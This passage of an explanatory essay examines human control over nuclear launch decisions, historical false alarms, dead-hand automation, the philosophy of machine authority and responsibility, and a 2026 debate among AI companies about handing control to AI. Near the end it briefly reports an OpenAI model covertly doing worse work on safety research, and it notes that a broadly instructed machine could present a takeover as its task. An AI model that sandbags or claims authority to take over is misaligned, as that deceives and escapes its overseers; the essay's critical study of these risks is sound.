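4. The president chooses a strike from a prepared list, asks for a new plan or waits.
5. To order a strike, the president proves their identity with a code from a card. The Pentagon's command center then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which takes about a minute.
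6. Launch crews check the message against codes from a locked safe, unlock the missiles and turn their keys.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and the president would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarines could fire after about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

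The US president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear launch. Advisers may object, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), they must then transmit and implement the order. Officers must still refuse an illegal order, as with any other weapon. In practice, only the senior officers at the command centers could do so, because a crew in an underground bunker does not know why the order was given.

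Below the president, the two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to notice if the other does something wrong. Launching a submarine's missiles takes four people. On land, five crews of two officers control a squadron of 50 missiles. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys to cast a vote, and two votes launch the squadron's missiles.

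This voting rule makes both a failed launch and a rogue launch unlikely. Suppose each crew has a 10% chance of not turning its keys, independently of the others. The launch fails only if at least four of the five crews hold back, which has a probability of

5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. Now suppose each crew has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without orders. If one vote were enough, the chance of a rogue launch would be about 1 in 200. Requiring two votes reduces it to about 1 in 100,000, and those crews would still need codes that they do not have.

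### Coded locks

A permissive action link keeps a nuclear weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, describes similar controls for long-range missiles and bombers, whose crews receive the necessary codes only with the launch order. These locks prevent thieves from using a stolen bomb and officers from launching on their own authority, even if they all agree to do so.

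The locks only check codes, so they give no protection when a president who has the authority to launch is mistaken, for example because of a false warning.

Other devices guard against accidents. One switch inside the weapon opens only for a specific pattern of pulses that signals human intent. The weapon cannot store this pattern, so a person has to enter it. A second switch opens only if the weapon senses the expected motion, such as a missile's flight through space. Some weapons also contain a system that destroys critical parts without human approval if it detects tampering. Machines can therefore already disable a nuclear weapon by themselves, but only to stop someone without a valid order.

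### The always/never rule

Specialists summarize the purpose of these controls as "always/never". A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) explains that the political scientist Peter Feaver calls this a dilemma because the two goals conflict. More locks make unauthorized use harder but add ways for an authorized launch to fail.

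The US military sets targets for "never" (no accidental detonation) and measures "always" (every valid order is carried out). Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a crash or fire. For "always", the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes annual reporting on the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step needed to carry it out.

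A machine that launched on its own reading of the sensors would violate the "never" requirement, since it could fire without an order from the president. Giving a machine the power to veto a valid order would violate the "always" requirement, because a mistaken veto during a real attack would prevent the country from responding. An enemy who learned what triggered the veto could trigger it deliberately, and one who merely suspected such a weakness might be less afraid to attack. Checking the codes in an order doesn't raise this problem, because the check only establishes that the order is genuine.

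A genuine order to launch can still be a terrible mistake. If a president orders a launch because of a false warning, it still satisfies the rule that nuclear weapons must work when properly ordered and at no other time. The people who assess the warning have to catch the error before the president gives the order.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that software simulating an attack had somehow entered the live warning display. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

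Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to wake Carter, a third call reported that other warning systems had detected no launches. This version comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. The numbers vary between accounts, and a later posting by the National Security Archive gives the number on the warning screens as 1,400.

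The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that staff checked with the radar sites, which had detected no attack. Tension with the Soviet Union was also low, so people doubted the warning from the start.

Seven months later, on June 3, 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared and then showed missiles launched from land, while the Pentagon's display showed something different.

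A faulty computer chip worth 46 cents caused the false warning. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD could not see what its equipment was sending.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate, found that staff had three reasons to disbelieve the displays: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. The error returned on June 6, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not come close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged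 the data and prevented any irreversible step.

Pavel Podvig's minute-by-minute reconstruction on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) is less reassuring. Staff could see direct data from satellites and radars that showed no attack, and NORAD told them within minutes that its sensors had found nothing. Yet the alert on June 3 lasted 33 minutes, and an airborne command post took off over the Pacific. Podvig argues that operators gave too much weight to a display of random numbers because their procedures required them to act on it. The operators did stop the alert, but they were slow to dismiss an error that was fairly easy to recognize.

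### What Stanislav Petrov decided

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control center, judged the alarm false. A real first strike would almost certainly involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the heat of missile engines.

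Petrov, whom popular accounts call the man who saved the world, was responsible for assessing a warning and had no authority to launch anything. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that he decided not to pass the warning up the chain of command, but by his own account he reported it as a false alarm. If he had reported a real attack, a launch would still have required his superiors to believe him and Soviet leaders to order retaliation before radars showed that no missiles were coming. Nobody knows what they would have done. Petrov removed one step on the path to a launch at a time when Soviet leaders feared an American attack, which was valuable even if later steps might also have prevented one.

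The computer's screen also showed the number of missiles, but Petrov asked why anyone would begin a nuclear war with only five. A programmer could have written a rule that small attacks are probably false alarms, but an enemy who learned the rule could have begun a real attack with a few missiles.

### Why an alarm is weak evidence

Satellites often detect heat that might come from a missile. From January 1979 through June 1980, US command posts held 147 conferences to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America, according to Hart and Goldwater. Four alarms led to a higher-level threat assessment. None was an attack, although one involved real Soviet missiles fired in a training exercise.

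Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack is 1% a year, that the warning system detects 99% of attacks, and that it gives a convincing false alarm once every ten years. When an alarm sounds, the probability that it is real is

P(attack | alarm) = 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.1) ≈ 9%

The figure would be below 0.4% if there were as many serious alarms as in 1979 and 1980. As with automatic braking, most alarms are false because real danger is so rare.

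By the threshold formula used earlier for automatic braking, launching would be justified only if this probability exceeded *C*/(*C* + *L*). *C* is the harm of launching when no attack is coming, which means starting a nuclear war. *L* is the harm of not launching when an attack is coming. It excludes the deaths the incoming missiles would cause, because a launch would not stop them. It covers only the lost advantage of firing land-based missiles before the attack destroys them, since the missiles on submarines at sea would survive anyway. Even if *C* were only ten times *L*, the president would need to be 91% sure that an attack was coming.

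A second kind of sensor can provide that confidence. Suppose radars confirm 99% of real attacks but only 0.1% of the satellites' false alarms. If both report an attack, the probability that it is real is about 99%, up from 9% with the satellites alone. This is why the United States has long required warnings from two sensors that work on different physical principles. Most of the benefit would disappear if both signals passed through the same faulty computer.

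The estimate also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In a severe crisis, officials might put the chance of an attack that week at 5%. They would then calculate that the same satellite alarm, without radar confirmation, was about 96% likely to be real. If they had overestimated the enemy's intent to attack, they would be almost certain of an attack that was not happening. Officials would find it much harder to maintain the skepticism that helped in 1979 during such a crisis.

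### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet leaders feared that a US strike could kill them and cut their communications before they could respond. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make sure that retaliation would follow anyway. Published accounts describe a sequence like this:

1. Someone switches the system on.
2. Sensors measuring radiation, ground movement and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
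3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it can't, launch authority passes to a small team on duty in a deep bunker.
5. The team can launch special rockets that transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

On these accounts, Perimeter determined who had the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and people in the bunker made the final decision. But their instruments would have indicated that their country was under nuclear attack and their leaders were silent. They would have had little reason to doubt the machine and, cut off from everyone else, no one to ask. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who studied the system, was uneasy about how much of it was automated.

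The evidence is limited. The National Security Archive notes that only Russian declassification could establish how the system evolved, and Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

Perimeter required stronger evidence than the Soviet satellites could give. It responded to explosions rather than to signs of a launch, so sunlight on clouds could not have triggered it. It may even have made a hasty launch less tempting, since leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths can wait to see whether a warning is real.

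The United States dealt with the same fear mainly by keeping people alive and in contact. It has airborne command posts that can take over if the centers on the ground are destroyed, and one type can launch land-based missiles directly on the president's order. Its submarines are hard to find. Both arrangements preserve the ability to retaliate without handing the decision to a machine.

### The deterrence argument for automatic launch

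A few American writers, including Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand. They reason that faster and stealthier weapons leave less time to respond, and that an enemy who knows retaliation is automatic gains nothing by killing the president.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a country could use automation to get away with aggression. Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. NATO might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would invite Russia's own destruction. The threat would be more believable if a computer were programmed to launch regardless. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has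 to swerve to avoid a crash.

In survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more effective. Participants generally found automated threats more credible or were more willing to back down, although the researchers describe the evidence as somewhat inconsistent. They consider automated nuclear systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them, but they worry that a government might find them tempting.

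The survey results show how people respond to an imagined crisis in which they know exactly what the machine will do. A real government would have to guess, because it could not inspect Russia's software, and Russia would have every reason to claim that nobody could stop the launch while secretly keeping a way to do so. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an early version of the study, acknowledges part of this problem. Participants in the first experiment read that a computer rather than Vladimir Putin would make the final decision. The researchers removed that wording from the second experiment because a real system might well include an override.

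A human override would make the threat of automatic launch less believable, but it would also be the last protection against a false alarm. If an automated system had a 1% chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 30 years would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The software could also misread an unfamiliar situation, since there is almost no data on nuclear war to train it with, and hackers might deceive it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the 737 MAX as a warning, though its pilots had a switch to cut off the automated control, which a launch system without an override would lack.

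The case for automatic retaliation is strongest for a country whose leaders and weapons could all be destroyed in one strike. It is weak for the United States, whose submarines already make retaliation likely.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Several governments have promised that people will decide on nuclear use, but the promises differ in scope and strength.

| Commitment | What it covers | Main weakness |
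|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions | A president can change it |
| US defense authorization act, December 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | A statement of policy with no penalty |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No definition or means of checking |
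| UN General Assembly resolution, late 2025 | Human control over nuclear command systems that include AI | Not binding; the United States and Russia voted against it |

The Pentagon does not seem to have published a newer posture review by early December 2026, so the 2022 review remains the fullest public statement of US policy. The 2024 law is harder to undo because repealing it would take an act of Congress, but it says what AI "should not" do and does not forbid any particular system. Members of Congress proposed a stricter ban on autonomous nuclear launch in 2023, but it did not pass.

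The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping was the first in which China publicly accepted the principle together with the United States. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls it a valuable first step. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that President Trump had not rescinded it "as far as we know", and no withdrawal seems to have become public since. Britain and France have made similar commitments, but Russia has not.

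More than 100 countries supported the UN resolution, but its practical effect is limited because the United States and Russia, which have by far the largest nuclear arsenals, opposed it. The US government had already endorsed human control in its own policy and law, so its vote was not necessarily a rejection of that principle.

The Biden–Xi statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could let AI produce the entire warning and still comply as long as a person gave the order. The 2022 review also covers actions critical to informing the president's decision. That would include judging whether an attack is real, but the review does not specify how much of the judging a person must do.

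### When AI shapes the warning

Nuclear warning has depended on computers for decades, and militaries are now adding AI to the work around it. Scharre and Depp report that AI for nuclear operations is a lower priority at the Pentagon than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on it continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps interpret vast streams of data. The two accounts are compatible, since AI can enter nuclear decisions through general intelligence tools that nobody bought for that purpose.

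AI could make warnings more reliable. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to remove false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare a heat signature with those of known missiles, or recognize that a sensor is faulty. A program that checked outgoing messages for errors might have immediately caught those caused by the faulty chip in 1980.

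Fewer false alarms would be an improvement, but each remaining one would be more convincing. In the earlier example, reducing convincing false alarms from one in ten years to one in a hundred raises the probability that an alarm is real from 9% to 50%. That is still far below the 91% needed to justify a launch. But staff who had never seen the system fail might treat its warnings as certain because of automation bias.

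The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, argues that human control means little if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that leaders have no choice. A president who sees only a screen showing a 97% chance of attack is formally in the loop but has no way to question the figure.

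In 1980, staff could check the processed display against data coming directly from satellites and radars. After the June alerts, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare the two, under most conditions, before sending crews to the bombers. Software that merged all the sensors into one assessment would remove this check unless the original data stayed visible. Podvig argues that calling NORAD would not resolve doubts about a warning if NORAD also did not understand how the AI had produced its assessment.

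Keeping a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person has at least one source of evidence that has not passed through the AI, enough time to consult it, and permission to conclude that the machine is wrong. Current commitments do not explicitly require any of these. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold one another to it.

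The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to hold regular independent reviews of how its nuclear systems could fail, including the systems that only supply information to them. Such reviews are worthwhile even for a government that distrusts treaties, since each country would be examining its own weapons for its own safety. They would be less effective if the reviewers could not access commercial AI models or if the models changed soon after the review.

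### Who should be able to block a launch?

Most proposals to limit the president's power would add a second person. Knight-Boyle reviews several of them:

- **Congress:** A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require congressional approval for a nuclear first strike.
- **The secretary of defense:** A bill by Representative Scott Peters would require the secretary to certify to Congress that an order for a first strike is valid and legal.
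- **Two officials:** Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the secretary of defense certify that the order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal, except when the country is under attack.

A declaration by Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, calls for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force.

Critics object that a second official could be dead or out of reach during an attack. Naming alternates would reduce this risk. If each of three officials had an independent 10% chance of being unreachable, all three would be unreachable only once in 1,000 cases. But one strike on Washington could kill all three, so their chances would not be independent during an attack, when it matters most that one of them can be reached.

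The proposals limited to first strikes largely avoid this problem. A president who decides to strike first usually has time to consult someone, as the driver of a stopped train does. At present, such consultation depends on personal initiative. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behavior, told military officials to consult him or the secretary of state before carrying out a nuclear order from Nixon. Officers would not have been obliged to comply with Schlesinger's instruction, but a law would at least make clear whom they must obey.

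Knight-Boyle doubts that any of these laws would work well. Giving an unelected official a veto over the commander in chief may be unconstitutional, and an official appointed by the president might approve the order anyway. The boundary between a first strike and a response can also be unclear, for example when an enemy seems about to launch. These objections have merit, but even a compliant official would need time to certify an order and would share responsibility for it, which might discourage a reckless strike but would not reliably stop it.

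An exception for enemy attack would also remove the second person during a convincing false alarm, which looks exactly like an attack. That is when the president would most need someone to question the evidence. To avoid mistaking a false alarm for an attack, decision-makers need more time or better evidence.

William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina therefore recommend taking land-based missiles off high alert and ending the option to launch them on warning. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after being turned off. Weaver also fears that two countries would race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis, and that the first to finish might be tempted to strike. A president could avoid both problems by leaving the missiles switched on but deciding in advance not to fire them until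 a nuclear explosion confirmed the attack. This policy would risk losing many of the missiles, and no enemy could verify it, but it would protect against false alarms without anyone needing a veto.

A machine could also withhold the launch codes until satellites and radars agreed that missiles were coming. It would have stopped a launch based on the displays of June 1980. But in a real attack, missiles from submarines might destroy the radars first, and an enemy able to jam the radars could block the response. The machine would also be useless against a reckless first strike, since no sensor can detect whether a president has a good reason to strike first.

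A soft protection like the one suggested for the Vincennes would keep most of the benefit. If radar had not confirmed the satellites' warning, the president would see a message saying so and have to repeat the order. A failed sensor would not prevent the country from launching, and the advisers on the call would have a specific reason to object.

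## Whether a machine can have authority over people

A machine that makes better decisions than its operator does not automatically have the right to overrule the operator, just as a passenger who drives better than the taxi driver has no right to grab the wheel. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring a right to command from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy", and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies this idea to superintelligent AI.

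Engineers use "authority" to mean what a person or machine is allowed to do. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, the power to give people a duty by telling them what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls this practical authority. It differs from theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does for a patient.

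Many machines that overrule people don't need practical authority. Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself instead of ordering the pilot to pull up. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) quotes an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone knocks out and locks up people who have a dangerous disease. That may be justified, but it is not an exercise of authority over them. Authority matters when a machine gives a person instructions, as TCAS does.

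### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that an authority must serve the people it directs. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out the conditions for this. The main one, the normal justification thesis, is that people act better on the reasons they already have by trying to follow the authority than by deciding for themselves. Getting the decision right must also matter more than making it oneself, which is true of a tax calculation but not of choosing a spouse. Finally, the authority must base its directives on the reasons those people already have.

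A directive that meets these conditions is pre-emptive, which means it replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of being one more thing to weigh. For example, drivers who see a speed limit sign should not work out for themselves what speed would be safe on that road.

A little arithmetic shows why it can be better not to weigh a directive again. Suppose that a share *a* of an authority's directives are right, and that a person rejects a share *d* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones. If rejecting a wrong directive always leads to the right action, second-guessing helps only when

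(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*

If 99% of directives are right and a person catches nine in ten of the wrong ones, they must wrongly reject fewer than about one good directive in 110 to make fewer mistakes than they would by always obeying. Few people could do that under pressure. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes a similar argument, that an AI system's track record can justify letting its output replace one's own reasons for a belief.

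Pre-emption has limits. A manager can settle how employees do a job, so an employee who knows a more efficient method should still do as the manager asks. But the manager's instruction does not cancel the employee's reasons to avoid doing anything dangerous or immoral.

### A collision advisory and an order to kill

TCAS meets Raz's conditions well. Half a minute before a collision, pilots who follow the advisory are more likely to survive than those who improvise, and they gain nothing by choosing the maneuver themselves. The computer uses the facts that matter most to the pilot, the other aircraft's distance and altitude. Under the current rule, an advisory overrides a controller's instruction unless following it would put the aircraft in immediate danger, which makes the advisory much like a pre-emptive reason with a limited scope.

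Part of this authority depends on other people's obedience, since a climb is safest when the other crew is following its own advisory to descend. Raz thought governments, too, usually need general obedience to be legitimate, because much of their value comes from coordinating people.

Raz also held that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen had a contradictory manual and no simulator practice with TCAS, so arguably they could not have known. If so, TCAS had no authority over them, which is an awkward result because obeying it would probably have saved 71 lives. Placani criticizes the requirement in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, and Kirby finds that some parts of Raz's work support it while others conflict with it. Whether or not the requirement holds, a regulator that wants pilots to obey a machine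 has to tell them so clearly beforehand.

An order to kill is a harder case. In a hypothetical 1,000 strikes, soldiers deciding for themselves would mistakenly kill 20 civilians, while soldiers following a targeting system would kill five. If the soldiers' main concern is to spare civilians, following the system seems to satisfy the normal justification thesis.

A critic could answer that killing, like marriage, is a decision people must make for themselves. But someone who insists on choosing their own spouse bears most of the consequences of a bad choice, whereas 15 more civilians die if soldiers insist on deciding for themselves.

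A better objection is that nobody may be able to establish the system's record. Everyone soon learns whether two aircraft have passed each other safely, but after a strike, investigators may never find out whether a dead man was a fighter, and the count of five civilians might rely on the system's own classifications. Without an agreed method, nobody can show that the system weighs civilian deaths correctly against military advantage either. Even if the system's record were excellent, a soldier would not be obliged to commit an obvious crime on its orders.

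### Darwall's objection

The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that Raz leaves out accountability. When a sergeant gives a private an order, the private becomes answerable to the sergeant, who can demand obedience and blame the private for refusing. Darwall's slogan is "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable". Superior knowledge cannot create this standing, and people can have it without special knowledge, as when someone tells a person standing on their foot to move.

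TCAS has no standing to hold a pilot accountable, because it cannot blame, accept an excuse or forgive. A pilot who ignores an advisory answers to the airline, the regulator and the passengers. If Darwall is right, the duty to follow the advisory comes from them, and TCAS only calculates what that duty requires. Many people would add that whoever gives orders must also be accountable for them, and a machine cannot be.

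A defender of Raz can reply with the case of a hiker alone in the mountains whose very reliable avalanche sensor signals that the slope ahead is unsafe. On Raz's account, the signal can replace the hiker's own guess about the snow. Darwall could call the signal good advice, since a hiker who ignores it is foolish but wrongs nobody. Raz compared following an authority to relying on "technical devices", because in both cases people use their own judgment to decide what to trust. Star and Delmas side with Raz against what they consider Darwall's strongest criticism, but they prefer a simpler definition of practical authority than either philosopher's.

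Both accounts lead an airline pilot to the same action, but they differ over who can lift the duty. If the pilot owes that duty to the regulator, the regulator can grant an exemption, such as for a test flight, however reliable the machine is.

### Consent and democratic standing

Pilots choose their profession and accept its rules, so their consent may explain why they must obey TCAS. Consent is harder to establish when a machine has power over a whole population. John Locke held that nobody is naturally subject to another person's commands, so political authority needs consent. Since few citizens give it explicitly, Locke argued that people consent tacitly by living in a country. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried onto a ship consents to the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. Citizens of a country that ran its courts and police through AI would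 be in the same position.

Raz gave consent only a small role. It could legitimize a government that almost met the other conditions, but it could not legitimize a bad authority. Requiring consent would also let people escape their duties to a perfectly just state by refusing to agree.

The democratic objection is harder to answer. A citizen who understands taxation better than the majority still has to pay the tax that the majority chose. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the normal justification thesis does not correctly identify when a democracy is legitimate. Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on treating people as equals in ways they can recognize. Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that justifying a decision does not show that the right body made it or that the body followed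 a proper procedure.

Raz defended democracy largely because it tends to produce sound decisions. This seems to imply that people should accept rule by a machine that decides better, but Raz's own conditions provide two replies. People may have reason to keep governing themselves even if they make somewhat worse decisions. They must also be able to evaluate an authority, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* warns that they may be unable to evaluate a machine far more capable than they are.

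People can sometimes rely on a machine's results instead of understanding how it works. Lazar notes that doctors can test a program's advice in randomized trials. But nobody can run such a trial on a machine that decides whether to go to war, and citizens disagree about which outcomes would count as success.

### Machines that carry out earlier orders

Many of these problems disappear if the machine has no authority of its own and only carries out an earlier order from designers, regulators or commanders. On US Airways Flight 1549, for example, the computer was enforcing Airbus's limit. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) argues that authority in law always comes from a rule of a particular legal system. If regulators repealed the rule on collision advisories, TCAS would be just as accurate, but pilots would no longer have a legal duty to obey it.

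On this view, an override is a conflict between two human orders, a general one given earlier and a specific one given now. Organizations usually follow the order from the higher rank or, if the ranks are equal, the later or more specific order. The people who write the general order can also decide whether it takes priority. Car regulators let the driver override automatic braking, while railway regulators don't let the train driver override the braking limit.

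The people who write a general order have time to think and are not frightened, but the person on the spot can see what is happening. The Patriot's classification criteria, for example, were poorly suited to the war in Iraq. An unconscious F-16 pilot, by contrast, gives no order, so Auto GCAS overrides only the position of the stick.

Hedlund (2020), in *När maskiner fattar beslut* ("When machines make decisions"), makes a similar point about software that handles welfare claims. The software works from premises that people have set, even though it may seem to decide independently. A human caseworker can consider circumstances that the software's formula leaves out.

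### When nobody specified the behavior

A machine's command is easiest to accept as an earlier human order when somebody wrote the rule behind it. MCAS did something nobody wanted, but it followed rules that its designers had written. Engineers choose the training data and the goal for a system that learns, but its behavior depends on a huge number of values that nobody set by hand. If such a system tells a pilot to avoid a collision by turning sharply left, a maneuver its designers never considered, it is not obvious that they ordered the turn.

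People also delegate tasks without foreseeing every step. A shipowner who tells a captain to bring the cargo home safely has authorized a detour around a storm, even if the owner never thought about storms. The left turn could count as delegated in the same way if the designers had approved turns as a type of response and tested the system in similar traffic, but not if they had approved only climbs and descents.

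Sometimes a machine does something nobody approved. The OpenAI model that covertly did worse work on safety research was following neither the company's earlier instructions nor its user's present ones, so on this view it had no authority for what it did. Broad instructions are more troublesome, because a machine told to benefit humanity could present almost any takeover as part of its task. Designers who want a machine's overrides to carry their authority therefore need to specify which types of action it may take, even if they cannot predict each one.

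### Responsibility without power

Automation can leave people responsible for outcomes they no longer have the power to change. The safety researcher David Woods calls this a double bind. Such an arrangement breaks the rule that nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority (*R* ≤ *A*).

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) imagines Jacinta riding in her self-driving car when a child runs into the road. Striped shadows from the trees delay the sensors, and when the car asks Jacinta to take over, she has too little time. The car hits the child. If the request makes Jacinta responsible, she takes the blame for a collision she could not have prevented.

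Designers could avoid this by giving the driver more time, but sometimes no more time is available. The alternative is to hold the manufacturer responsible, because it decided when the car would signal the driver to take over and what the car would do if the driver didn't.

### The responsibility gap

When a machine that learns causes harm, it may seem that nobody had enough power to be responsible. Andreas Matthias made this argument in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. People are normally responsible for a harm only if they had some control over what caused it and could have known what might happen. When a machine learns to do something unforeseen, its programmers and users may lack both control and knowledge. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be blamed either.

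According to Hedlund, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed in January 2017 to make robots legally responsible as "electronic persons", but the European Commission did not pursue the idea. Hedlund doubts that punishment would mean anything to a self-driving car.

Porter replies to Matthias and Sparrow by tracing responsibility back to the decision to delegate. A drunk driver may have little control at the moment of a crash but is still responsible for choosing to drink and drive. Similarly, people who let a machine act without them are responsible for what it does, even if they could not control or foresee it at the time. These people include the person who used the machine and those who designed, restricted and approved it.

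Porter treats blame as a further question. People deserve it if they were negligent or if the machine's purpose did not justify the risk. In another of Porter's examples, an autonomous missile destroys a terrorist group's munitions factory, but debris contaminates a village's only source of clean water and endangers 100 people. The harm is traceable to the army and the missile's developers. They deserve blame if they were careless or if destroying the factory did not justify the risk to the villagers.

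This reply closes most of the gap. But sometimes everyone was careful and had a good reason to use the machine, so nobody deserves blame for the harm. Victims can still receive compensation. Hedlund notes that employers can be liable for what their employees do, partly because they choose whom to hire and can better afford to pay. The same reasons apply to a company that chooses to use a machine.

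Hedlund asks whether the problem is a gap in responsibility or a blurring of it among developers, distributors, users and policymakers. Blurred responsibility can be just as bad for a victim as a gap, because each party can blame the others. It helps to name a responsible person in advance, as armed forces do when they hold a commander answerable for an attack.

Responsibility can therefore extend further than authority. When a machine does something nobody approved, it acts without anyone's authority, but the people who chose to release it are still responsible for that choice.

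### The November 2026 argument among AI companies

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. On November 25, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. These employees reportedly argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

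Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

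Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". In *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

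Executives at other companies had already spoken against a handover. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch".

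In a lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticized what he called a silent consensus in the industry that AI will take control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think it inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Ball published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were his own rather than OpenAI's. If a handover is likely, people have reason to prepare for it, but its likelihood would not give the machines a right to rule.

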